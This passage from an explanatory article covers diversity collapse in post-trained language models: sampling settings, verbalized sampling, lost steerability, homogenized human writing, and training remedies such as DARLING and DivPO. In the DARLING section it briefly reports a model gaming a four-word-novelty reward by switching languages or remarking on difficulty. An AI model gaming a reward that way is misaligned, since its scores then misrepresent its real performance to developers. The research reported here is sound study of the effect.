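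Real models behave similarly. Janus got nonsense from text-davinci-002 before getting new opinions about bugs, and West and Potts got invalid answers along with less predictable numbers. *Verbalized Sampling*, which tested six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reports that higher settings generally made poems more varied but worse.

Developers can cut off the unlikely tokens before sampling. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability such as 95 per cent. Min-p sampling drops any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. Both would remove the nonsense from the example, but nucleus sampling at 95 per cent or a min-p of 0.05 would also remove "Maria". A min-p of 0.005 would keep it, but the same setting has to suit every other position in the story.

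Some recent models don't let developers change the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1.0 as the only permitted value for that model, the version before Anthropic's current 5.2. OpenAI warns in its *Create chat completion* documentation that support for such settings varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer quoted an error message showing that GPT-5 mini accepted only the default of 1. But according to another forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content*, more of OpenAI's reasoning models now accept a temperature when developers set reasoning effort to "none".

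### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling needs no special settings. The user asks the model for several answers and an estimate of how likely each one is. In the paper's main example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one every time, about coffee filing a police report because it got mugged. The researchers then added an instruction before the request: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The model returned five different jokes, including one about sad coffee being "depresso", with stated probabilities from 0.07 to 0.18.

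A user can read all five jokes or have software draw one at random using the stated probabilities. The probabilities add up to 0.62, so after rescaling, the joke listed at 0.18 would come up 29 per cent of the time. The effective number of jokes in the list is about 4.8, compared with 1 for the repeated police report joke.

The researchers propose that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests, so it repeats the same joke when asked for one but gives several different jokes when asked for a list. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the most typical response should resemble the spread of answers that the model learned in pretraining. Their proof of this last step assumes that the model can report that spread with little or no error.

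*Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with ordinary prompts. The table shows embedding distances as percentages, averaged over models from several companies. Each method produced 30 answers per prompt, and the list methods generated five at a time.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
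| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Much of the gain comes from asking for a list. A list without probabilities achieved 66 per cent of the improvement for poems, 59 per cent for stories and 89 per cent for jokes. The probabilities mattered more in human ratings, at least for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with ordinary prompts, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with probabilities. But each task used only one model, and a single person rated most of the pairs.

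Quality fell slightly with verbalized sampling. An AI judge scoring out of 100 gave it 0.9 points less than ordinary prompting for poems, 2.8 less for stories and 1.2 less for jokes. Longer lists were more varied but worse, so the researchers usually asked for five answers at a time. When the model reasoned before writing its list, its poems scored higher for both diversity and quality.

The researchers also report that larger models benefit more, but for poems this depends on the version of the prompt. With the basic prompt, the diversity score rose by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.4 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, so the advantage for larger models came entirely from the Gemini pair. When the prompt had the models reason first, the larger model gained more in both families.

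### How much of the base model's variety comes back

The researchers also used verbalized sampling on successive versions of Tülu 3 70B. With ordinary prompts, the diversity score fell by about three-quarters, from 22.5 for the base model to 5.3 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the DPO version scored about 15, or 67 per cent of the base model's score.

This is good evidence that a prompt could still recover much of the lost variety. But the figure comes from one model family, and it is a ratio of scores, not a count of recovered answers. The 15 points could include ideas the base model rarely produced, while some of its common ideas were still missing.

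A better test is whether the answers appear in realistic proportions. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet said California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, California came up five times and the answers covered 20 states. A separate test compared the stated probabilities with how often each state appeared in a collection of about 900 million web documents. Claude's stated probabilities were closest to the web frequencies, with a KL divergence of 0.15, compared with 0.44 for a plain list and 0.76 for ordinary prompting. A plain list of all 50 states gives each one equal weight, so the stated probabilities add information. The web collection is only a stand-in for Claude's training data, and states are a much simpler subject than stories or opinions.

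Verbalized sampling also made simulated people more realistic as a group. Models played potential donors talking to a fundraiser, and researchers compared the models' donations with those from real conversations. The gap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.39 to about 0.20. The average error for individual conversations hardly changed, from 0.65 to 0.63. The models had become better at reproducing the mix of generous and reluctant people, but little better at predicting how much each person would give.

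### Accuracy, safety and later tests

Extra variety would be of little use if it came from wrong answers. On 300 factual questions, the models' top answer was right on average 31 per cent of the time with ordinary prompts and 33 per cent with verbalized sampling. However, Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, gave at least one correct answer among five for 60 per cent of questions with ordinary prompts, but only 50 per cent with the basic version of verbalized sampling. On questions with many valid answers, such as naming a state, the share of correct answers fell from nearly 100 per cent to 96.

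The researchers also gave six models 353 harmful requests to check whether the prompt made them refuse less often. The refusal rate was 98.2 per cent with ordinary prompts and 97.5 per cent with verbalized sampling, a difference of two or three requests per model that could easily be chance. When asked for several answers, the models mostly gave several differently worded refusals.

A later comparison found less benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking for all possible answers, and sometimes did worse, so the paper left it out of its main experiments. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with GPT-4o, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6 per cent. With the small Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3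 per cent.

Much of the difference comes from where the instruction is placed. When the plain request also went into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), GPT-4o covered 76.3 per cent, slightly less than with verbalized sampling. Someone who wants a long list of valid answers can therefore ask for one. The probabilities seem more useful for drawing answers in realistic proportions.

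They also let users ask for less typical answers. The researchers asked for answers with a probability below a chosen threshold, and diversity generally rose as they lowered it. On questions with a limited set of answers, the benefit levelled off at around 10 per cent, and below 1 per cent the models often returned nothing. This can work even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because asking for answers below 10 per cent also tells the model to avoid obvious ones.

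*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists other methods that leave the model unchanged, including prompts in different languages and random strings added as a source of chance. These methods work only if the model can still produce the missing answers.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training can remove that ability. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, including individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty versus a preference for structure.

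For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, for 12 runs per combination of model and method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They created the preference data without human raters, by marking the answers on one side as preferred. They kept about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

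A neutral prompt measured the model's default answer. A steering prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer when steered towards each side in turn, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero.

Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88 per cent of the test questions. That fell to 27 per cent after 48 of the more than 1,300 SFT updates, and to 0.9 per cent by the end, when the model chose the trained side on nearly every neutral question. The results were almost the same for work and family, two subjects absent from training, so the model had learned a general preference and not just the answers to particular questions.

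The DPO results show that a model can remain largely steerable even when its default narrows. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every setting of β, which controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With β = 2, the stronger hold, the model could still be steered to change sides on more than 80 per cent of questions, but with β = 0.05 the figure fell below 25 per cent.

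RLHF had similar effects on multiple-choice answers. The model chose the trained side on 52 per cent of neutral questions with β = 0.2, and on 92 per cent with β = 0.001. (Dierking and colleagues list their settings as 1/β, so their 1,000 is a β of 0.001.) Steerability fell during training at every setting, and faster when β was small. The default at β = 0.001 was just as one-sided when a quarter of the training labels favoured the other side. When the labels were split 55 to 45, the model still chose the trained side 70 per cent of the time.

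The RLHF figures are less reliable than those for SFT. The researchers inferred the model's choice from the probabilities of the letters A and B, but after RLHF these two letters together often had less than half of the total probability, so the more probable letter may not have reflected what the model would have written.

### What happens when the model answers in its own words

The loss was much smaller in free text. An AI judge rated written answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the requested side. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 away from its trained side, it averaged 5.1 after SFT, down from 6.3 before any training. It could still argue for the opposing view in its own words, although it almost never picked that view from two options. The free-text result is probably more relevant to someone who wants help writing an essay.

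In written answers, steerability after RLHF fell with longer training, but it didn't fall further when the KL penalty was weaker (a smaller β). The model trained with β = 0.1 ended with a score of 4.3 and the one with β = 0.001 ended with 5.4, whereas a simple account of training pressure would predict a lower score for the model with the weaker penalty.

### Why steering failed

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but gives its usual answer anyway. To separate these, Dierking and colleagues showed the model a principle and two answers, and asked which answer matched. Llama 3.1 passed this recognition test for both sides on 76 per cent of questions before SFT and on 11 per cent afterwards. It also failed the test on most of the questions where steering failed.

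The researchers then trained the collapsed models only on recognition questions, using the correct answers for both sides. Recognition rose to 94 per cent and steerability to 95 per cent, while the models still chose their trained side on 90 per cent of neutral questions. Their written answers also became steerable again, although some models produced more malformed text. A modest amount of extra training may therefore let a developer restore a model's ability to depart from its chosen default while keeping that default.

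This doesn't prove that failed recognition caused the steering failures. The two kinds of prompt are worded alike, so practice on one could directly improve the other, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. A model can also be steerable without passing the recognition test. At the start, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88 per cent of questions but recognised both sides on only 76 per cent, so on at least 12 per cent it followed instructions that it had apparently failed to understand.

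A smaller experiment with opinion-survey questions further weakens the link between recognition and steerability. The researchers trained models towards the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent while recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent, so failed recognition can't explain the loss. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 per cent.

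Dierking and colleagues made all this training one-sided to isolate the effect. They don't present it as a picture of commercial assistants, whose developers combine many goals and also train them to follow varied instructions. They also did each training run only once, so the size of the random variation is unknown. The experiments show that models can lose steerability, but not how much today's assistants have lost. For released models, Dierking and colleagues cite earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues, who found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

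### More attempts at mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, users can look for rare answers by sampling many times and having a program check each one. The evidence here concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not RLHF. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce, but put some others out of practical reach.

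One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right number 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the RLVR models kept an advantage even with many attempts. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to hard problems, so guessing doesn't explain all of the base models' correct answers.

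Another objection is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, using a KL penalty and occasionally resetting the reference model. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its starting model had failed on every attempt. RLVR can therefore expand the range of tasks a model can solve, at least under those conditions. But Clay and colleagues found in their small controlled setting that the starting model still matters.

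*PRISM* (2026), a paper on a method for more varied sampling, describes how narrowing can hold back further training. Once a model's attempts are all variants of one solution, the reward provides little new information and improvement stalls. Users benefit from the base model's advantage only when they can make many attempts and check the results reliably.

### Can prompting undo what training did?

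Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their study of Olmo 3 that diversity collapse can't be addressed just by changing how people use a finished model. The Tülu 3 result seems to contradict this, since a different prompt brought the diversity score back to two-thirds of the base model's without further training.

The two studies tested different methods. Karouzos and colleagues requested one answer at a time, and their main change to a finished model was skipping its written reasoning, so their results don't rule out that asking for a list could help. Their conclusion is too broad if it means that prompting can't help. It is more convincing as a claim that prompting can't restore the full range.

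In Tülu 3, SFT and DPO together removed about 17 points of diversity, and verbalized sampling restored fewer than 10, so about 44 per cent of the loss remained. *PRISM* concludes more cautiously from the Olmo study that training data and learned weights, as well as the sampling method, can reduce diversity.

Their view is strongest on steerability loss. Dierking and colleagues used a steering prompt that was already about as forceful as a prompt can be, and the collapsed models still chose their trained side until they were trained further. A direct test of the disagreement would be to use verbalized sampling on each version of Olmo 3 and label the views in the answers. This would show which of the base model's views return and which stay missing however the user asks.

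## For which uses does the narrowing matter, and does it reach what people write?

Someone who asks an assistant for a fact wants the same answer as everyone else, but someone who asks for a riddle may not. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that whether sameness is a fault depends on the task, so researchers should decide what ought to vary before they measure variety. The paper sorts requests into eight types.

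| Type of request | Example | What should differ between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The country |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The number |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | The method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
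| Factual account | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Creative elements, such as tone or theme |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The view |

It can be hard to tell whether a question has only one correct answer. The largest Spanish-speaking country is Mexico by population but Argentina by area. A model that always says Mexico will mislead every user who meant area.

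The answer to a mathematics problem should stay the same, but the method may vary. A student can find that 196 has nine divisors by listing them, or by factorising 196 into 2² × 7² and multiplying 3 by 3. A student who didn't follow the first explanation needs the second. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues more generally that a system can answer correctly and still narrow people's access to knowledge if it only ever presents one explanation or line of reasoning.

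Creative requests allow a much wider range of answers. A riddle that reuses the same trick in different words is hardly new. On contested values, uniform answers present one view to a great many people. Users can ask for another view, but this works less well if training has also weakened the model's ability to argue for it, as Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training did.

Varied answers are also harmful when a question has only one correct answer. When Jain and colleagues used a high temperature or a general request for diversity on such questions, models gave about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one was wrong. On mathematics problems, the general request did not produce different methods, but asking specifically for different methods produced two or three among five answers.

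The researchers also had 11 people judge whether 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers differed in a way a user would care about. Ratings from AI judges that accounted for what should vary in each type of request correlated with the human judgments at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. The test was small and left out mathematics, but it supports measuring variety differently for different tasks.

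These types describe what one person would notice after asking several times. It is harder to notice when different people get the same answer. If a million people each ask once for a gift idea and all get the same good suggestion, none of them has a reason to complain. The sameness becomes a problem when people's work is read together, as college application essays are. Whether that happens depends on how much of a model's sameness remains in what people write with it.

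### Essays written with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether people's essays become less diverse when they write with a model. They hired 38 native English speakers with experience of writing or copy-editing. In each session, a writer produced three argumentative essays of around 300 words: one alone, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, which was tuned on human feedback. The order was random, and each essay was on a different topic. The ten topics came from a New York Times series for students and included the most important things students learn at school. This produced 300 essays, ten per topic in each condition.

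When a writer pressed the Tab key, the software offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could edit or reject all of them. The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the writers' words from the model's.

Writers used GPT-3 and InstructGPT about equally. They made just over nine requests per essay and accepted a suggestion about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-3 contributed 36 per cent of the characters in the finished essays and InstructGPT 32 per cent. The task suits a base model well because a half-written essay only needs continuing. Feedback tuning brought no visible gain in usefulness here to offset the loss of variety, although acceptance rates are weak evidence of essay quality.

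To compare content, Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 summarise each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average. They scored the similarity of two lists with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They also grouped similar key points and counted how many distinct ones remained.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
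| Similarity of key points on the same topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were about 8 per cent more similar in their key points than essays people wrote alone, and the difference was statistically significant. The increase with GPT-3 was under 3 per cent and could have been due to chance. The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but the InstructGPT essays had the lowest share at all four cut-offs the researchers tried. At the cut-off in the table, a hundred essays written with InstructGPT contained roughly 40 fewer distinct points than a hundred that people wrote alone.

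The sameness came from the suggestions that writers accepted. InstructGPT's five suggestions were more alike than GPT-3's, with an average similarity of 0.20 versus 0.11. InstructGPT often repeated the wording of the question, so "selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times in the essays written with it. The phrases people wrote themselves were about as varied as when they worked alone, and their own key points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. Since the model supplied only a third of each essay, the effect could well be larger when people ask an assistant for a complete draft.

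This design can link the loss to post-training, though imperfectly, because one of the models had no assistant training. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, was newer than the GPT-3 model and may also have differed in pretraining. The experiment also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. The significance test for similarity treated the essays' scores as independent, but each score depends on the other essays, and the same people wrote in all three conditions. The result may therefore be less certain than it looks. In a permutation test, which avoids some of these assumptions, essays written with InstructGPT also had significantly fewer distinct key points.

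### Brainstorming

Concern that AI narrows brainstorming goes back at least to *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024). The models of that time are now several generations old, and pooled results are a better guide to the size of the effect. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety between users. A related conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), argues that the effect still matters because so many people use similar systems.

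Using a model's ideas can benefit an individual while reducing the variety of ideas in a group. *AI与人* (Liu, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a test in which Emily Wenger of Duke University compared the creative thinking of 22 AI models and 102 people. The models' ideas were more original than the people's when scored one at a time, but they were also more alike. Someone who adopts one of these ideas may therefore be right to think it better than their own. The test included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training made the ideas similar.

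### Published writing since ChatGPT

Experiments with a few dozen writers cannot show whether writing in general has changed. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for a change across more than 880,000 texts. Most were stories from Reddit, local news articles from the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers measured how much writing complexity varied between texts in each month from January 2018. The news data ended one year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the other two sets ended two years after it.

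After the release, variation began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, and their variation then fell nearly three times as fast. Only the news articles showed a significant immediate drop.

The researchers then used software to estimate what share of each month's texts AI had written. That share helped predict later changes in variation among the abstracts, with a delay of five months, and the Reddit stories, with a delay of 20 months, but not among the news articles. The Reddit result may not be reliable, because the test used 20 past months of both series as predictors and had only 83 months of data. Even a sound prediction would not rule out other causes, such as a change in who was posting.

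A rewriting experiment gives firmer evidence about cause. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rephrase them or correct their grammar. The variance in complexity fell significantly in ten of the 12 main combinations of model, source and instruction, by a reported 21 to 50 per cent. The one clear exception was Llama 3 correcting the grammar of abstracts, which raised variance by about 23 per cent. The rewrites mostly preserved meaning, with 87 per cent scoring above 0.95 for embedding similarity to the original.

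Rewriting also hid clues about the writers. The researchers trained software to infer traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from people's original texts, then applied it to the rewritten ones. Its scores fell by about six percentage points on average. For age group, they fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing. The software also more often misclassified writers as older, male or Democratic.

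Some writers might welcome this, since it makes them harder to profile. But Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's press release, warns that language-based assessments in recruitment and mental healthcare could become less reliable. The fall in scores may overstate how much information disappeared, because the researchers trained the software only on original texts, and software trained on rewritten texts might learn to use the remaining clues.

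The experiment shows that rewriting by these assistants makes style more uniform. It had no base model for comparison, so it can't show that post-training is responsible. A base model asked to correct a story might also correct it in conventional ways, or might not correct it at all. The study measured complexity of style, so it can't show whether people's arguments or plots have converged.

### Facts from chatbots and from web search

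People also use assistants to find information, and a narrow range of answers could limit what they learn. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured that range for 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. For each of 155 topics, they used 200 different prompts, such as a request for an essay on the topic, and they split 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of different claims, using the same formula as for the metaphors about time. They also adjusted the samples so that a model with many rare claims would not look less varied because the sample had missed them.

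In every family except Alibaba's Qwen, newer models generally made a wider range of claims than older ones, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains from one generation to the next. GPT-5, the most varied model, had an effective number of 2,621 claims, but the top 40 Google results for each topic had 3,110, about 19 per cent more. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers sampled the search results less completely than the models' answers.

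This improvement could be compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that each model's answers had become more alike since 2024, though the two seem to conflict. Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, which measures output diversity, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording, which comes closer to measuring range. Newer models could contain more knowledge and respond more fully to different requests while still giving similar answers when the same request is repeated.

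Giving a model search results to draw on increased the effective number of claims by about 650, from an average of about 940. Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about local topics reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia. But false claims count as much as true ones in these scores, so some of the variety may be error. And few people would read all 40 search results or ask an assistant the same thing in 200 ways.

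All the models had been through instruction tuning, so the study cannot isolate the effect of that tuning. The results count against the simple prediction that each generation of assistants must offer a narrower range of facts than the last. Changes in pretraining could have widened the range even if post-training was still narrowing it.

### Does culture resist uniformity?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani warn in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) that assistants risk standardising reasoning as well as language. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reviewed about 740,000 hours of content and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", had become more common in everyday conversation, according to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026). Dehghani told Axios that people who don't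 use chatbots are starting to write like them because the style seems influential. Padmakumar and He found no such imitation, but they observed writers only in single sessions.

The convergence may also favour some cultures over others. Liu describes an experiment in which people in India and the United States wrote with AI autocomplete. Essays became more alike within each country, and the Indian participants' wording became more American. Descriptions of Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, became generic.

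In the same article, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, argues that although globalisation has reduced the number of languages, new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. People also want to be distinctive, especially when others might mistake their writing for a machine's. Many now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, so a style can lose its appeal by becoming common.

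This is a good reason not to assume that today's trends will continue until everyone writes alike. It applies more to style than to ideas, because people can react only to sameness they notice. A writer who sees "delve" everywhere can learn to avoid it, but the writers in Padmakumar and He's experiment could not see that other people's essays were making the same points.

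## Can training keep both reliability and variety?

People can't correct sameness they don't notice, and better prompts recover only part of the variety that post-training removes, so researchers have tried changing the training itself. Some alter the rewards, others the preference pairs or the KL penalty, and one team lets the developer decide how often each viewpoint should appear. Most of these methods have raised diversity scores in small experiments. Their effect on quality depends largely on how well they separate good unusual answers from bad unusual ones.

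### Extra reward for rare good answers

Even at its optimum, ordinary RLHF leaves equally good answers in the proportions the reference model gave them, so a rare one stays rare. MARA, the reward correction that GX-Chen and colleagues tried on the numbers 1 and 2, offsets this. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. The good answer that the reference model finds most likely serves as the anchor, z, and every good answer y then earns

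r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. Suppose all three coffee jokes count as good, β is 0.1, and the anchor is the pun, which has a reward of 1.0.

| | Reference probability | Reward under MARA | Share in the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | 0.5 | 1.00 | One third |
| Riddle | 0.3 | 1.05 | One third |
| Anecdote | 0.2 | 1.09 | One third |

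The riddle's bonus is 0.1 × log(0.5 / 0.3), or about 0.05. In the exact solution, that bonus multiplies the riddle's weight by 5/3, which makes it equal to the pun's.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. The reward model originally gave the jokes scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, MARA makes the jokes equally likely despite these differences. With a threshold of 0.85, the anecdote gets no bonus and its share falls to about 3 per cent.

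MARA also equalises the probabilities of exact texts, not of ideas. If a model can word the pun in 30 ways and the anecdote in ten, and every wording is equally likely, the pun still comes up three times as often. An experiment with models that design drug molecules is consistent with this. In one task, MARA found about 4 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the molecules did not cover a wider range of structures.

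The results for chat were modest. Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per prompt before training and 4.1 after training with MARA, or 4.6 when the researchers also reversed the direction of the KL penalty. Each average has a margin of about 0.25, so the smaller gain could be chance. Embedding diversity was no better than after ordinary reinforcement learning. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues say they gained diversity "with no loss in quality". A second reward model, not used in training, did score MARA's answers higher, but no people judged them.

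The method Sinha and colleagues used on puzzles divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs. Without a KL penalty, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so the three jokes would get 37, 33 and 30 per cent. A mediocre joke with half the pun's reward would still appear half as often as the pun. Proportions also make little sense for a Bradley-Terry reward model, because its scores have no fixed zero point. The method suits RLVR better, since a wrong answer there earns exactly zero.

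### Rewarding answers that differ in meaning

To reward new ideas instead of new wordings, training needs some way to recognise when two answers amount to the same thing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier on human judgements to do this. Their method, DARLING, samples several answers to a prompt and gives each one the reward

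quality × share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores. A bug joke with a quality of 0.9 therefore scores 0.6, less than one of the other jokes with a quality of 0.7.

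The researchers started with two Llama models already trained as assistants and trained them further on 10,000 chat prompts, using a reward model to score quality. They compared DARLING with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt. The win rates come from GPT-4o, and the last column shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

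| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original assistant | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| With GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| With DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original assistant | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| With GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| With DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING appears to improve both quality and variety, but part of the quality gain comes from a separate change to GRPO. Li and colleagues also removed the step that divides rewards by their spread, which can magnify noise. Removing that step alone raised the 8B model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent, and DARLING's lead over this fairer baseline is under three points. The evidence for the gain in variety is stronger, since GRPO without the step still produced only 2.28 distinct answers. That gain may be somewhat inflated, though, because the classifier used in training was trained on the same human labels as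 NoveltyBench's own.

In one published example, training with DARLING may also have weakened instruction following. The user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said they did not need to hear the whole thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. These answers are more varied and probably more useful, but the model justified each one at length.

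The evidence is stronger in mathematics, where a program checks the answers. Li and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3 4B on contest problems using DARLING, which multiplies an answer's reward by its diversity. A wrong answer has a reward of zero, so even an unusual mistake gets no reward.

| Qwen3 4B | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3% | 50.2% |
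| After GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| After DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

This result also depended on measuring variety by meaning. When the researchers instead rewarded unusual four-word sequences, the model earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its first-attempt accuracy fell below GRPO's.

### A mode for one answer and a mode for many

DARLING makes a model more varied on every request, including those with one correct answer. Mode-conditioned training, the main subject of *Forty Shades of Blue*, instead makes the variety depend on the system prompt. During training, the model answers each prompt once under each of six system prompts, "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. A user who wants one answer leaves the role out.

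Each answer receives a quality reward and, if it is good enough, a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five. Using the nearest answer prevents one odd reply from raising the bonus for all the others. To set the quality threshold for the bonus, the researchers scored five answers from the original model and added a margin to the lowest score. They also penalised excessive length, replies in the wrong language and mentions of the role labels.

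The trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, compared with 18 before training. The original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times when asked for a well-received book that often appears on top book lists. The six roles each chose a different book, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus* and *The Night Tiger*. It is doubtful that all three often appear on such lists, and their similar titles suggest that the roles had not become entirely independent.

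Assigning roles to the untrained model was much less effective than training, which produced 77 per cent higher embedding diversity. The size of the gain over the original model is less certain, because the conference abstract of *Forty Shades of Blue* reports a 29.1 per cent increase in embedding diversity, while the full paper reports 155.5 per cent.

A model can also be trained to write several answers in one response. *Escaping the Mode* does this with verifiable rewards for the whole set, and one version also trains the model to state its confidence in each answer, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A confidence of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if the diagnosis is correct and 0.49 if it is wrong. On question-answering and medical tests, the sets were more diverse and contained more of the correct answers than repeated samples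 from models trained to give one answer. A doctor weighing possible diagnoses would find such a list more useful than the same likely diagnosis repeated five times.

### Changing the preference pairs

Developers who use DPO can encourage variety by choosing training pairs differently. Ordinary DPO often pairs the best answer with the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization*, or DivPO (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses the most unusual of the good answers as the preferred one and the most typical of the poor answers as the rejected one.

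A setting called ρ determines how many answers count as good or poor. At ρ = 30 per cent, an answer counts as good if its reward lies in the top 30 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest rewards. At zero, the method compares only the best answer with the worst.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent people, each with a name, a city of birth and a job. The original assistant named more than 10 per cent of them Astrid. On average, 24 per cent of its names, cities and jobs were unique. DPO with newly generated answers at each step cut this to 9 per cent, whereas DivPO raised it to 54 per cent. DivPO also raised the share of replies in the required format from 46 to nearly 100 per cent, so the model became both more varied and more reliable on this narrow task.

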